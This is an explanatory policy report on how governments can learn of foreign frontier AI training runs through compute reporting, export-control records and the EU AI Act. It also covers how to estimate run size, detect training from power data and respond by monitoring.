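# How governments can respond when compute reports reveal foreign frontier AI training

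## What compute reporting is and what it can reveal

Compute reporting is a legal duty to tell a government about large AI chip holdings, cloud rentals or training runs. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Depending on the law, the duty may fall on the company that exports the chips, the company that rents them out, the operator of the data centre that houses them, or the developer of the model. Researchers and officials began pursuing the idea seriously around 2023. It relies on the fact that the most capable models take so much hardware to build that a developer can hardly build one without other companies noticing.

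A government can question and regulate AI developers at home, but a developer abroad may have no legal obligations to it. The government may first learn of a foreign training run from a report by a chip exporter or a cloud company. How officials can sensibly respond depends on what such a report contains and whether anyone had to file one. The law requires less reporting than much of the policy literature implies.

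### Why other companies notice a large training run

A model learns during a training run, a continuous process in which a large group of chips processes data and adjusts the model's internal numbers. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed on numbers with a fractional part. American policy has often used 10^26 FLOP as the threshold above which a run deserves attention, while the European Union uses 10^25, a tenth as much. One high-end chip from 2023, sustaining about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need roughly 8,000 years to reach 10^26, so developers connect thousands of chips to finish in months.

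Frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, have needed more and more compute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cited an estimate that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, much faster than hardware had become cheaper. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips and single customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, or more. Few developers can pay for such a data centre up front, so many rent from a compute provider, also called a cloud or infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider.

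A chip exporter knows how many chips of each type it shipped, and to whom. A compute provider knows more. According to Heim and colleagues, it has at least the billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is working, and from these it can probably work out whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much compute the job has used. It cannot see what data went into the training, or whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, unless it has direct access to the customer's code and data. A good report from a provider could therefore give the customer's name, the amount of compute used and the likely activity, but not the model's purpose or how capable it will be, which the provider doesn't know.

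The customer's name may be the least reliable part of a compute report. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice from banking, verifies who a customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. Cloud companies had little tradition of such checks. When the US Commerce Department asked the industry in 2021 what information it collected before opening an account, the industry answered that it had no uniform practice, though companies normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Resellers make customers even harder to identify, because a company can rent capacity wholesale from an American provider and pass it on to customers the provider never deals with.

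The largest technology companies own their data centres, so they can train models without renting compute from a provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, all Chinese, among these companies, alongside American ones. The paper proposes counting internal use of compute as provision, so that a developer cannot escape oversight by supplying itself. That works only where the law applies. If a Chinese company trains a model in China on chips it already owns, no foreign provider has anything to report.

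### Chips under control, computing power not

Export controls gave governments a second reason to care who was renting compute. These laws require a company to get a licence before it sends listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to certain foreign buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has intermittently extended the controls over advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they need for frontier models. China is in Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, which also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.

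Those controls covered physical chips but not the rental of computing capacity. BIS had advised in January 2009 that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy a restricted chip could still use one in somebody else's data centre, for instance in Southeast Asia, which the industry calls remote access. For years no American rule stopped this, and officials in the US had no systematic way to see it.

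Egan and Heim wanted the government to start by finding out who was using large amounts of AI compute. In 2023 they noted that American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before providing advanced AI compute, and they proposed adapting the customer checks that banks use. The government would set a threshold in total computing operations. They argued that providers could apply it easily because they already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations. Above the threshold, a provider would check the customer's identity, keep records, look for fraud, and report to the Commerce Department any customer that matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. Officials would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

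Egan and Heim wanted the reports partly for early warning. The customers using the most training compute are roughly the ones working at the frontier, so a government that watches them should learn of a sudden advance sooner than one that waits for the product launch. They also wanted more precise control than a chip ban allows. Exported chips can't be recalled, and by the time a buyer has gradually accumulated enough of them to matter, the exporting country has lost track of them. A cloud provider, however, knows how much compute each customer uses and can cut off the supply at any moment. Egan and Heim therefore concluded that a blanket ban on Chinese cloud use would be a mistake. It would reduce American companies' market share and push Chinese developers towards their own hardware or providers elsewhere, out of sight. They preferred to monitor everyone above the threshold and refuse compute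 to particular entities of concern.

The argument has a weakness, which the two partly acknowledged. It assumes that the customers worth watching will keep renting from providers under American law after those providers begin to report them. A developer with something to hide has a reason to leave, or to split its work among several providers so that none of them sees a run above the threshold. This is why the two insisted on cooperation between providers and similar rules in other countries, neither of which existed in 2023.

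### The reporting duty that Washington drafted

President Biden took up much of this in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. He directed the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model that could be used for hacking and other "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The legal basis was an emergency about foreign hacking. President Trump had addressed that emergency in January 2021 with Executive Order 13984, which called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and Biden's order added the reporting of training runs. Until the department settled its own technical definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of machines in a single data centre with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second.

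The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on 29 January 2024, combined the two orders. Under it, cloud companies would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report training runs, including any that a foreign reseller told them about. Each report would have to at least identify the foreign person and state that a training run met the criteria. The draft also included a power to cut off compute by barring foreign users from accounts.

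The proposal gave a provider only 15 calendar days to report a covered transaction, counted from the transaction or from the day the provider had "knowledge" of one. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that a covered transaction had happened or would happen. A provider therefore could not protect itself by declining to look. Because the duty covered transactions that "could result" in the training of such a model, some reports would have reached Washington before the training run began, or at least before it ended, which is what matters most for early warning.

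The draft rule did not settle what counted as a large model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the Secretary of Commerce would determine and publish the technical conditions later. Without them, a provider could not have been sure which customers to report.

Industry also had objections, most of which it had already raised in the 2021 consultation. Some commenters thought that malicious users could evade any identity check, and some predicted that foreign customers would move to non-American providers if the government could restrict their accounts. Companies also expected substantial costs, whereas Egan and Heim had expected a light burden because providers already hold the usage data. Both views can be right, because Egan and Heim's scheme covered only the few customers above a very high threshold, while the identity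 checks in the BIS draft would have applied to foreign cloud customers in general, most of whom will never train an AI model.

In 2024, Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and others examined what else compute providers might do, using Biden's order as a case study. They proposed four roles. As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would preserve high-level usage data and link it to real companies. As verifiers, they would confirm customers' claims, such as that a run had stayed below a reporting threshold. As enforcers, they would limit or refuse compute to customers who broke the rules. The researchers compared providers to airlines, which record and identify passengers and deny boarding in specified cases, and to banks under money-laundering law. They worried that governments were relying on AI companies to report on themselves, even though those companies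 had growing incentives to obscure the results. Providers could give governments a second source of evidence.

They also listed open problems. Methods for telling training from other work had to hold up even when customers disguised their workloads, and the scheme depended on many countries adopting it, since AI work would otherwise move to the country with the least oversight.

### Which duties exist today

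US federal law does not currently appear to require anyone to report a foreign customer's training run. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had ordered that such a rule be written. The January 2024 draft of the rule seems never to have been finalized. The revocation left in place Trump's 2021 order, which authorizes identity checks but does not require reports of training runs.

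The nearest substitute came almost two years later and works differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote access rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly requires a licence for advanced chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. It also imposes several duties to collect or hand over information. (Under a recent executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its official documents.)

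| Duty | Who informs whom | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Cloud company to Commerce Department, once a rule existed | Foreign person trains a large model with potential for malicious cyber use | At least the person's identity and the existence of the run | Left to the rule | No longer in force: Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
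| US cloud proposal (January 2024) | US cloud company to Commerce Department, also for foreign resellers | "Knowledge" of such a transaction, including a high probability of one | The same minimum, plus anything the rule added | 15 calendar days | Proposal; apparently never final |
| Remote access rule: KYC records | Foreign data centre to chip exporter, who must be able to show BIS | Supply of advanced chips to a foreign data centre | The data centre's customer checks, including ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau | Before the transaction; no routine filing | In force |
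| Remote access rule: monthly reports | Exporter to BIS | Licence-free supply to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Parties and their parents, destination, further end users, product, processing performance, quantity, date | First business day of the next month | In force |
| Remote access rule: recommender filing | Exporter to BIS | Data centre serves a D:5 or Macau company only for a commercial recommender system | An online report on the arrangement | Condition of using the exclusion | In force |
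| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developer to European Commission | General-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Information showing that the model meets the criterion | Without delay, two weeks at most | In force since August 2025 |

None of the three American duties in force produces a report of a training run. The monthly reports come closest in form. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes them as a condition for exporters to ship without a licence to American-headquartered companies in five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with a buyer or country other than the declared one. BIS learns from the reports how many chips went to, say, an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, but not what anyone computed there.

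The KYC records reveal more about the data centre's customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter must obtain information about the foreign data centre's own customer checks, in particular whether persons in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. Law firms differ slightly on what follows if the data centre refuses. Holland & Knight's paper and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) read the rule as presuming that the exporter then knows of a forbidden use, while A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a red flag that the exporter must resolve before it proceeds. Either way, the exporter has a strong motive to ask. The inquiry also covers a customer from an unobjectionable country that trains models for a Chinese client. But the data centre gives this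 information to the exporter, not to BIS, which has to request it.

Licence applications may be the richer source. Data centres that were already renting significant compute to companies from D:5 countries or Macau must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies has to identify itself as a supplier of such customers. BIS has also advised companies to voluntarily disclose past shipments that broke an older rule, including shipments to data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the total compute. It is too early to know how many will come forward. Their applications and disclosures will describe the capacity available to a customer, who could use it to train a frontier model, serve an existing one to the public, or do much else. The remote access rule's threshold measures the processing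 performance of the chips a customer can access, whereas Egan and Heim's measured the number of operations in a job.

The legal basis is also less certain than the table suggests. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without it.

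The European duty is the only one in the table that specifically concerns model training and is in force. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that criterion or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate compute well in advance and so know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. The Commission can therefore be notified before the model is finished. The duty applies to both European and foreign developers if they place the model on the EU market, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A developer with no plans to place its model on that market need not notify the Commission. The Commission also relies on developers to report themselves. Heim and colleagues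 criticized the Act while it was still a proposal because it lacked practical means, such as random inspections, of finding out who had failed to comply.

Parts of the early American proposals survive in altered form. The record keepers are now mostly exporters and foreign data centres, and the enforcer is a data centre that needs a licence to keep a Chinese customer. The remote access rule has no verifier to confirm how large a run was. Egan and Heim's early warning is also missing, unless an official pieces it together from shipment data, licence files, European notifications, intelligence and the developer's announcements. In practice, a "compute report" of foreign frontier training will often be compiled from such sources. Writings that begin with a provider's notice arriving 15 days after the contract describe a system that the United States planned but did not build.

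Suppose that the pieces do add up to a foreign training run. The responses open to a government fall into four families:

- Watch: leave the run alone, and gather information about it and about the model that comes out.
- Restrict: cut off rented compute, chips, or access to markets and suppliers.
- Coordinate: share the finding with other governments and act together with them, or negotiate with the developer's own.
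- Coerce: threaten the developer or its government, or disrupt the run.

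## Working out what a report shows

Officials will rarely find a frontier training run identified as such in a shipment record, a licence application or a provider's usage log, so they have to infer it. It is best to start by calculating how large the run could be, because this takes only arithmetic and rules out many cases at once. Officials then need to know who controls the customer, whether the chips are training a model or doing other work, how much time is left, and whether any separate evidence supports the inference.

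### How large a run the chips allow

Engineers estimate the size of a training run by multiplying four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak is the speed it would reach if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that peak it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. For a large run, 40% is a reasonable assumption.

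Nvidia's H100, a high-end chip from 2022, can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. A developer therefore needs about 32,500 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

The remote access rule sets its threshold in a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is the American measure of chip power. A chip's TPP is its peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100's is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, gives the same conversion. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s deliver about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day and would need over ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The 90-day run takes about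 43 times as many chips. A customer just above the American threshold has therefore rented a very small cluster by frontier standards.

The same sums for the B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, come out as follows:

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, in trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 989 | about 2,250 |
| TPP per chip | about 15,800 | about 36,000 |
| Chips at the 12 million TPP threshold | about 760 | about 330 |
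| Chips for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | about 3,250 | about 1,430 |
| Chips for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | about 32,500 | about 14,300 |

The newer chip cuts the counts by more than half, but the factor of 43 stays the same because TPP rises in proportion to speed. A total of 12 million TPP means a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second, whichever chip is used. Exporters must include TPP and quantity in their monthly reports to BIS, so an official can estimate the largest possible run from those reports without looking up the chip.

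The estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. These chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that trains at the lower precision needs about half as many. Published figures also differ. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the formula gives only about 38,000, and a figure of 60,000 would fit a chip that peaks at about 630 trillion. An official given such a figure by a provider should ask which peak speed, precision and utilisation the provider assumed.

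Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how much compute a customer used. The theoretical method multiplies the number of chips allotted to the customer by the hours and an assumed utilisation, which a provider can do from billing records. The empirical method uses measurements of how busy the chips actually were. Both methods give the customer's total compute, which is an upper limit on any single job, since the customer may have used it for one large run or hundreds of small ones.

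Upper limits are still useful. Suppose an exporter reports 8,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia. One customer using all of them for one job would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 37 days and 10^26 in about a year. Unless the site holds other chips, the official can rule out a 10^26 run there this quarter, but not a 10^25 run, which would be large enough to count as high-impact under European law.

### Who controls the customer

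Heim and colleagues found that customers can falsify much of the information providers hold about them, including billing and IP addresses, but can hardly alter the record of how much hardware they used. An official may therefore know fairly precisely how much compute was used while knowing almost nothing about the customer.

The remote access rule covers companies based in D:5 countries or Macau and their subsidiaries elsewhere. It also covers access through an intermediary, as National Law Review (2026) explains. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule extends to customers of any nationality that supply models to such companies. The name on the contract therefore does little to show whether the rule applies, so the official has to find out who owns the tenant, who pays, whose engineers log in and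 who receives the finished model.

When banks carry out enhanced due diligence on high-risk clients, they may commission an intelligence report on the people who ultimately own a company. Heim and colleagues think compute providers could do the same, because very few customers ask for enough hardware to train a frontier model. Such checks would be quite practical for a few dozen customers, though not for every cloud account.

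The Malaysian state of Johor, which has much of the overseas capacity for Chinese tenants, illustrates the limits of public information. DayOne runs the two largest of these sites. ChinaTalk reports that an unnamed technology company known for short videos accounts for 69% of DayOne's revenue, and infers that the company is ByteDance. That is a good guess, but it doesn't show how many chips the customer uses or what it uses them for.

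Intermediaries make it harder to work out who is using the chips. ChinaTalk cites Megaspeed as a sign that computing capacity reaches Chinese firms through businesses that look harmless. The company has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation in the United States, though an investigation does not establish wrongdoing. Even if the exporter's paperwork is entirely correct, a shipment record may name an intermediary of that size rather than the real user.

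### Training, or work that resembles it

A provider can first check the scale of a customer's computing. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips on a fast internal network. The chips would be busy at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little traffic with the internet. A service that answers users' questions has more outside traffic, because it exchanges data with those users, and its load varies with demand. The researchers interviewed six commercial providers and learned that companies often already collect this kind of data to improve their service.

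Physical measurements can add to the provider's data or replace it. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference, the running of a finished model, has no fixed rhythm because requests come and go continually. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre and looked for the training rhythm with a method borrowed from sonar, which can track the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. When the simulated operator did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

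Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested only one chip, an Nvidia H200. They clamped a current probe around its power cable and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training was recognisable mainly by the optimiser update, when the chip rewrites the model's internal numbers at the end of each step.

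Both teams also tried to hide the training. Gargiulo and Kulp disguised it as inference in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. For three of the four, a detector trained on the other disguises still caught the training at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise mixes small updates to a few added parameters with long stretches of inference. The detector caught it only 48 to 88% of the time until the researchers added a rule to check for the brief dip in power during an update. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the only successful disguise was extreme variation in the amount of work per step. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93 to 267% more compute for the same result.

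These results are promising, but an official looking at a foreign data centre will usually be unable to use either method. The probe that measures electric current has to be inside the server. The power meter can be at the building's electricity input, but it has to take at least two readings a second, far more than a utility needs for billing, and the operator must not be able to tamper with it. Both methods require somebody to let an inspector in. Nobody has yet tested the building-level method on measurements from a real data centre.

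Frontier training is rare, so even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than real ones. If ten of 1,000 customers above the American threshold are training frontier models, a classifier that is right 95% of the time for both groups will flag nine or ten of them and about 50 of the others, so about five in six alarms will be false. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which classifiers reached 95% accuracy on a related task, distinguishing types of AI model, but they doubt that a 5% error rate is acceptable when an alarm goes to a regulator.

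Inference will probably cause most of the false alarms. ChinaTalk notes that the 12 million TPP threshold is low enough to catch large inference deployments. A company that serves a popular chatbot may rent as many chips as one that trains a model. Identity checks are also less useful for inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that training customers are usually large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas an inference service receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software.

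Recommender systems, which choose the next video or product to show a user, are even harder to distinguish from frontier training. Big platforms run them on AI chips and also have to train them. The remote access rule's exemption for them covers ranking, filtering and suggesting content, but not generating it. According to ChinaTalk, it is up to BIS to decide how to interpret and verify that distinction. If DayOne's largest customer is ByteDance, that customer has an obvious need for recommenders and also the means to train frontier models. The amount of capacity in Johor doesn't show whether it is being used for recommenders or for frontier training.

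Scientific computing can also resemble training. Some of it runs for weeks on the same chips. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues built detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so any program that alternates calculation with data exchange about once a second could set it off.

### How much time is left

The formula can be rearranged to give the duration of a run, which is the target FLOP divided by the chips' combined working speed. Suppose a developer has been using 32,500 H100s for 30 days on a run of 10^26 FLOP. The run needs another 60 days at 40% utilisation, or another 90 days at 30%. The official seldom knows the target, and the developer can change it, so an official working from hardware records can do little better than estimate a range of finish dates.

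Training may already be under way by the time an official reads a report. An exporter that ships chips on the first of the month need not tell BIS until the first business day of the following month. A developer that started a 90-day training run immediately would be a third of the way through by then, though operators need time to install and test the machines first. A licence application from an existing data centre may describe capacity that a tenant has long been using. Usage records are much more useful because they show when the load began. A European notification can be better still, since it may arrive before training starts.

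Responses that work by taking chips away also stop being useful well before the run's end date. Developers save copies of the model during training, so a government that interrupts a run in its last week leaves the developer with a nearly finished model, which it can complete elsewhere with little compute.

### Runs that nobody reports

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list detectability among the reasons compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. But a training run can be detectable without anyone having to report it to the government in question.

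A developer can divide a training run among providers. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in finance, where criminals break a large payment into smaller ones to avoid automatic reports. In the simplest version, a developer rents 32,500 H100s from each of four providers in turn, for about 22 days each, and moves the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider sees only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. To catch this, Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, because each provider could then see that the customer would reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at that rate.

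Splitting a training run across sites is a harder way to avoid a threshold as low as the American one. The developer would need to use 43 sites at once to keep each below 12 million TPP, and BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that work as one. Using shell companies is easier, because the rule depends on somebody recognising that the customer is Chinese.

The largest gap is the compute that Chinese companies do not rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access provided about a fifth of China's total AI compute in November 2026, and about a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. It calls these numbers illustrative, but if they are roughly right, about two-thirds of the compute on which a Chinese developer could train a frontier model produces no record at any foreign provider. Exporters recorded the quantity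 of some of those chips, but there is no such foreign record for chips designed and made in China. ChinaTalk also notes that the remote access rule does not currently cover Chinese companies that rent compute in the United States, though it expects BIS to clarify the point.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can make a run look less important than it is. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model thereby picks up some of the abilities that the original developer gained through a much larger run. If the strong model belongs to someone else, its owner's chips produce the answers, and in the owner's accounts this looks like ordinary customer traffic. An official who examines the copying developer's compute sees only the second, smaller run. However, as ChinaTalk observes,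 a company that wants to offer a distilled or stolen model to many users still needs compute to run it.

### Compute as a guide to capability

Governments care about what a model can do, and even an exact FLOP count measures that only indirectly. The count became a popular guide because, over the past decade, developers who used more compute got better models fairly predictably. In a 2025 law article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues accept this connection while allowing for "occasional surprising leaps". They also warn that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs.

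DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit speed. By the formula, that is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold and a twenty-fifth of 10^26. In January 2025 the company published R1, a model built on V3, which came close to OpenAI's best released model on mathematics and programming tests. The chip-time figure is DeepSeek's own and leaves out its earlier experiments, so the whole effort used more compute. Even so, a government waiting for a report of 10^26 FLOP would not have received one.

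The second change is in when developers use compute. In pre-training, the main run, a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers used to follow this with refinement that took comparatively little compute. After pre-training newer "reasoning" models, they use extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. In July 2025 xAI, an American developer, said it had used reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training for its Grok 4 model.

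Reinforcement learning affects detection as well as the compute count, because much of its compute goes into generating attempts, which is technically inference. A provider that watches for one long, steady, tightly connected job may misread a large part of the training as ordinary use of a finished model. The power method of Kimpson and colleagues is likewise designed for synchronous training, in which all chips work in step. Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which improves some answers without adding training compute.

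Commentary from 2026 mostly assumes that the connection has weakened. ChinaTalk expects the gap between American and Chinese models to be narrower than the gap in compute, because followers can learn from leaders, distil their models or steal them. *Beyond Training* discusses Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have made control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete. The argument is stronger for using models than for training them. Users of an open-weight model no longer depend on a few providers, but training the model still took a large cluster.

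Pistillo and colleagues still defend thresholds, but their claim is modest enough to be consistent with most of the evidence. They treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and want governments to update it regularly. Compute is an objective measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Sastry and colleagues likewise concede that narrow models trained with little compute can be dangerous and need other safeguards.

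The filter is somewhat less useful for foreign developers, though. When a domestic developer crosses a threshold, the government can demand documents and test results. A foreign developer may not answer, so further scrutiny has to rely on other sources. Updating the threshold also creates more work. If efficiency gains halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a government would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25 after two years to keep catching the same ability. About 8,100 H100s can do that much computation in 90 days, and far more companies have 8,100 chips than have the 32,500 needed to reach 10^26 in the same time. The lower threshold would flag many more ordinary projects, and somebody would have to examine each one.

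A high compute count is better evidence of what an organisation is trying to build than a low one. An organisation that uses 10^26 FLOP to train a single model is almost certainly trying to build something near the frontier, even if it fails. At 10^25, it may be doing something routine, or it may be getting close to the frontier with less compute, as DeepSeek did.

### Grading the evidence

An official can grade each claim separately, because the same document may be excellent evidence for one and worthless for another.

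| Claim | Shipment or licence record alone | Provider's usage data alone | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site could support a run of a given size | Strong, as an upper limit | Strong | Electricity supply; independent counts of data-centre capacity |
| A particular foreign company controls the customer | Weak: it repeats what the parties declared | Weak to moderate | Ownership records, payments, access logs |
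| The chips are training a large model | Almost none | Moderate | Power measurements beyond the operator's control; inspection; the developer's own statements |
| The run will end around a certain date | Almost none | Moderate, if the start date and likely target are known | The developer's plans or a regulatory notification |
| The model will be at the frontier | None | Weak, somewhat better for very large runs | Tests of the model; the developer's earlier models |

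A site's electricity supply is a convenient check on its size. Kimpson and colleagues assume in their simulation that each chip draws up to about 1,100 watts, including overhead. At that rate, the 32,500 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would draw about 36 megawatts, so a building with a 5-megawatt connection could not host the run. According to ChinaTalk, Megaspeed was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia, which would be enough for about 62,000 such chips, but this is evidence only of capacity.

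Other confirmation comes only after training, too late for a government that hoped to act during it. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers carry the "fingerprint" of Blackwell chips, which the developers could only have rented or smuggled. If the method holds up, it could link a finished model to a type of hardware, and so to a set of suspicious shipments, but so far it is one analyst's work. Intelligence collection might provide evidence earlier.

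Sources also need to be independent to confirm each other. Suppose a data centre operator tells its exporter who its customers are, the exporter passes this on to BIS, and the operator repeats it in its licence application. The three files agree, but they all rest on one statement by a company with a commercial interest in the answer. A bank record or a former employee who names the same customer would add more than a fourth file repeating the operator's claim. Evidence that no training run is taking place deserves the same attention. If the supposed training cluster exchanges heavy traffic with the internet all day and goes quiet at night, it is probably serving users.

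## Monitoring without intervening

A government that suspects a foreign training run can leave it alone and keep gathering information. It may also leave the run alone by default, because nobody decides how to respond to a report. Deliberate monitoring requires officials to question the compute provider, have intelligence agencies investigate the developer, brief whoever will have to deal with the finished model, strengthen defences before its release, and test it once it is out. They also need to set a date for reconsidering whether to intervene, since some other responses stop working once training ends.

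### Finding out more

The easiest next step is to question the company that supplied the first document. In the United States this falls to BIS, which can ask an exporter for the customer checks it obtained from a foreign data centre, and can question a data centre that has applied for a licence. The most useful answers cover what shipment records leave out, such as who pays and when heavy use began. BIS has less leverage over a foreign data centre that hasn't applied for a licence, though one that wants more American chips may cooperate.

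Questioning a data centre's operator about a tenant can alert the tenant to the inquiry. The tenant may be the data centre's largest source of income, so the operator may well mention that BIS has been asking about it. If BIS asks the same questions about every large customer at the site, the tenant can't tell that it was the reason for them, but BIS then has many more answers to check.

The provider usually won't know how large the developer wants the run to be, when it plans to release the model, or whether it will publish the weights (the trained parameters). Intelligence agencies may be able to find out. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed that the NSA, the CIA and the FBI assign people and equipment to collect intelligence on Chinese regulators, the executives and research leads of Chinese AI developers, the developers' computer systems, their IT suppliers and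 chip companies. The agencies would work in one place under common leadership, and their analysts would see all the raw intercepts and reports from human sources. They would then warn senior officials when a Chinese project was about to become dangerous or when someone was evading the chip controls.

IFP also wants the agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without the operator's cooperation. That would fill a gap, because the power measurements described earlier require somebody to let an inspector in. The proposal implies that the agencies are not yet organised this way, but their work on Chinese AI is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much is missing.

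If more analysts see the raw intelligence, one of them is more likely to connect a shipment record with an engineer's remark, but the agency is also more likely to lose its source through a leak. A government may break into a developer's network only to monitor it, but a developer that discovers the break-in can't be sure whether the intruder came to read files or to sabotage the training run.

### Who needs to know

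BIS receives the shipment and licence records, but it doesn't test models or defend networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like BIS, is in the Commerce Department. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns companies that run power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. IFP wants the White House to spell out these roles, with CAISI as the central source of technical expertise. CAISI's analysis would support the NSA and CISA on cyberattacks, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on biological risks and the Treasury on threats to the financial system. Until someone settles these roles, a BIS official who learns that a Chinese developer is a month from finishing a large model has to work out which agencies to alert.

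In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests models, and the National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations on cyber defence. The UK appears to have no compute reporting requirement of its own, so its officials would probably first hear of a foreign training run from an ally or from British intelligence.

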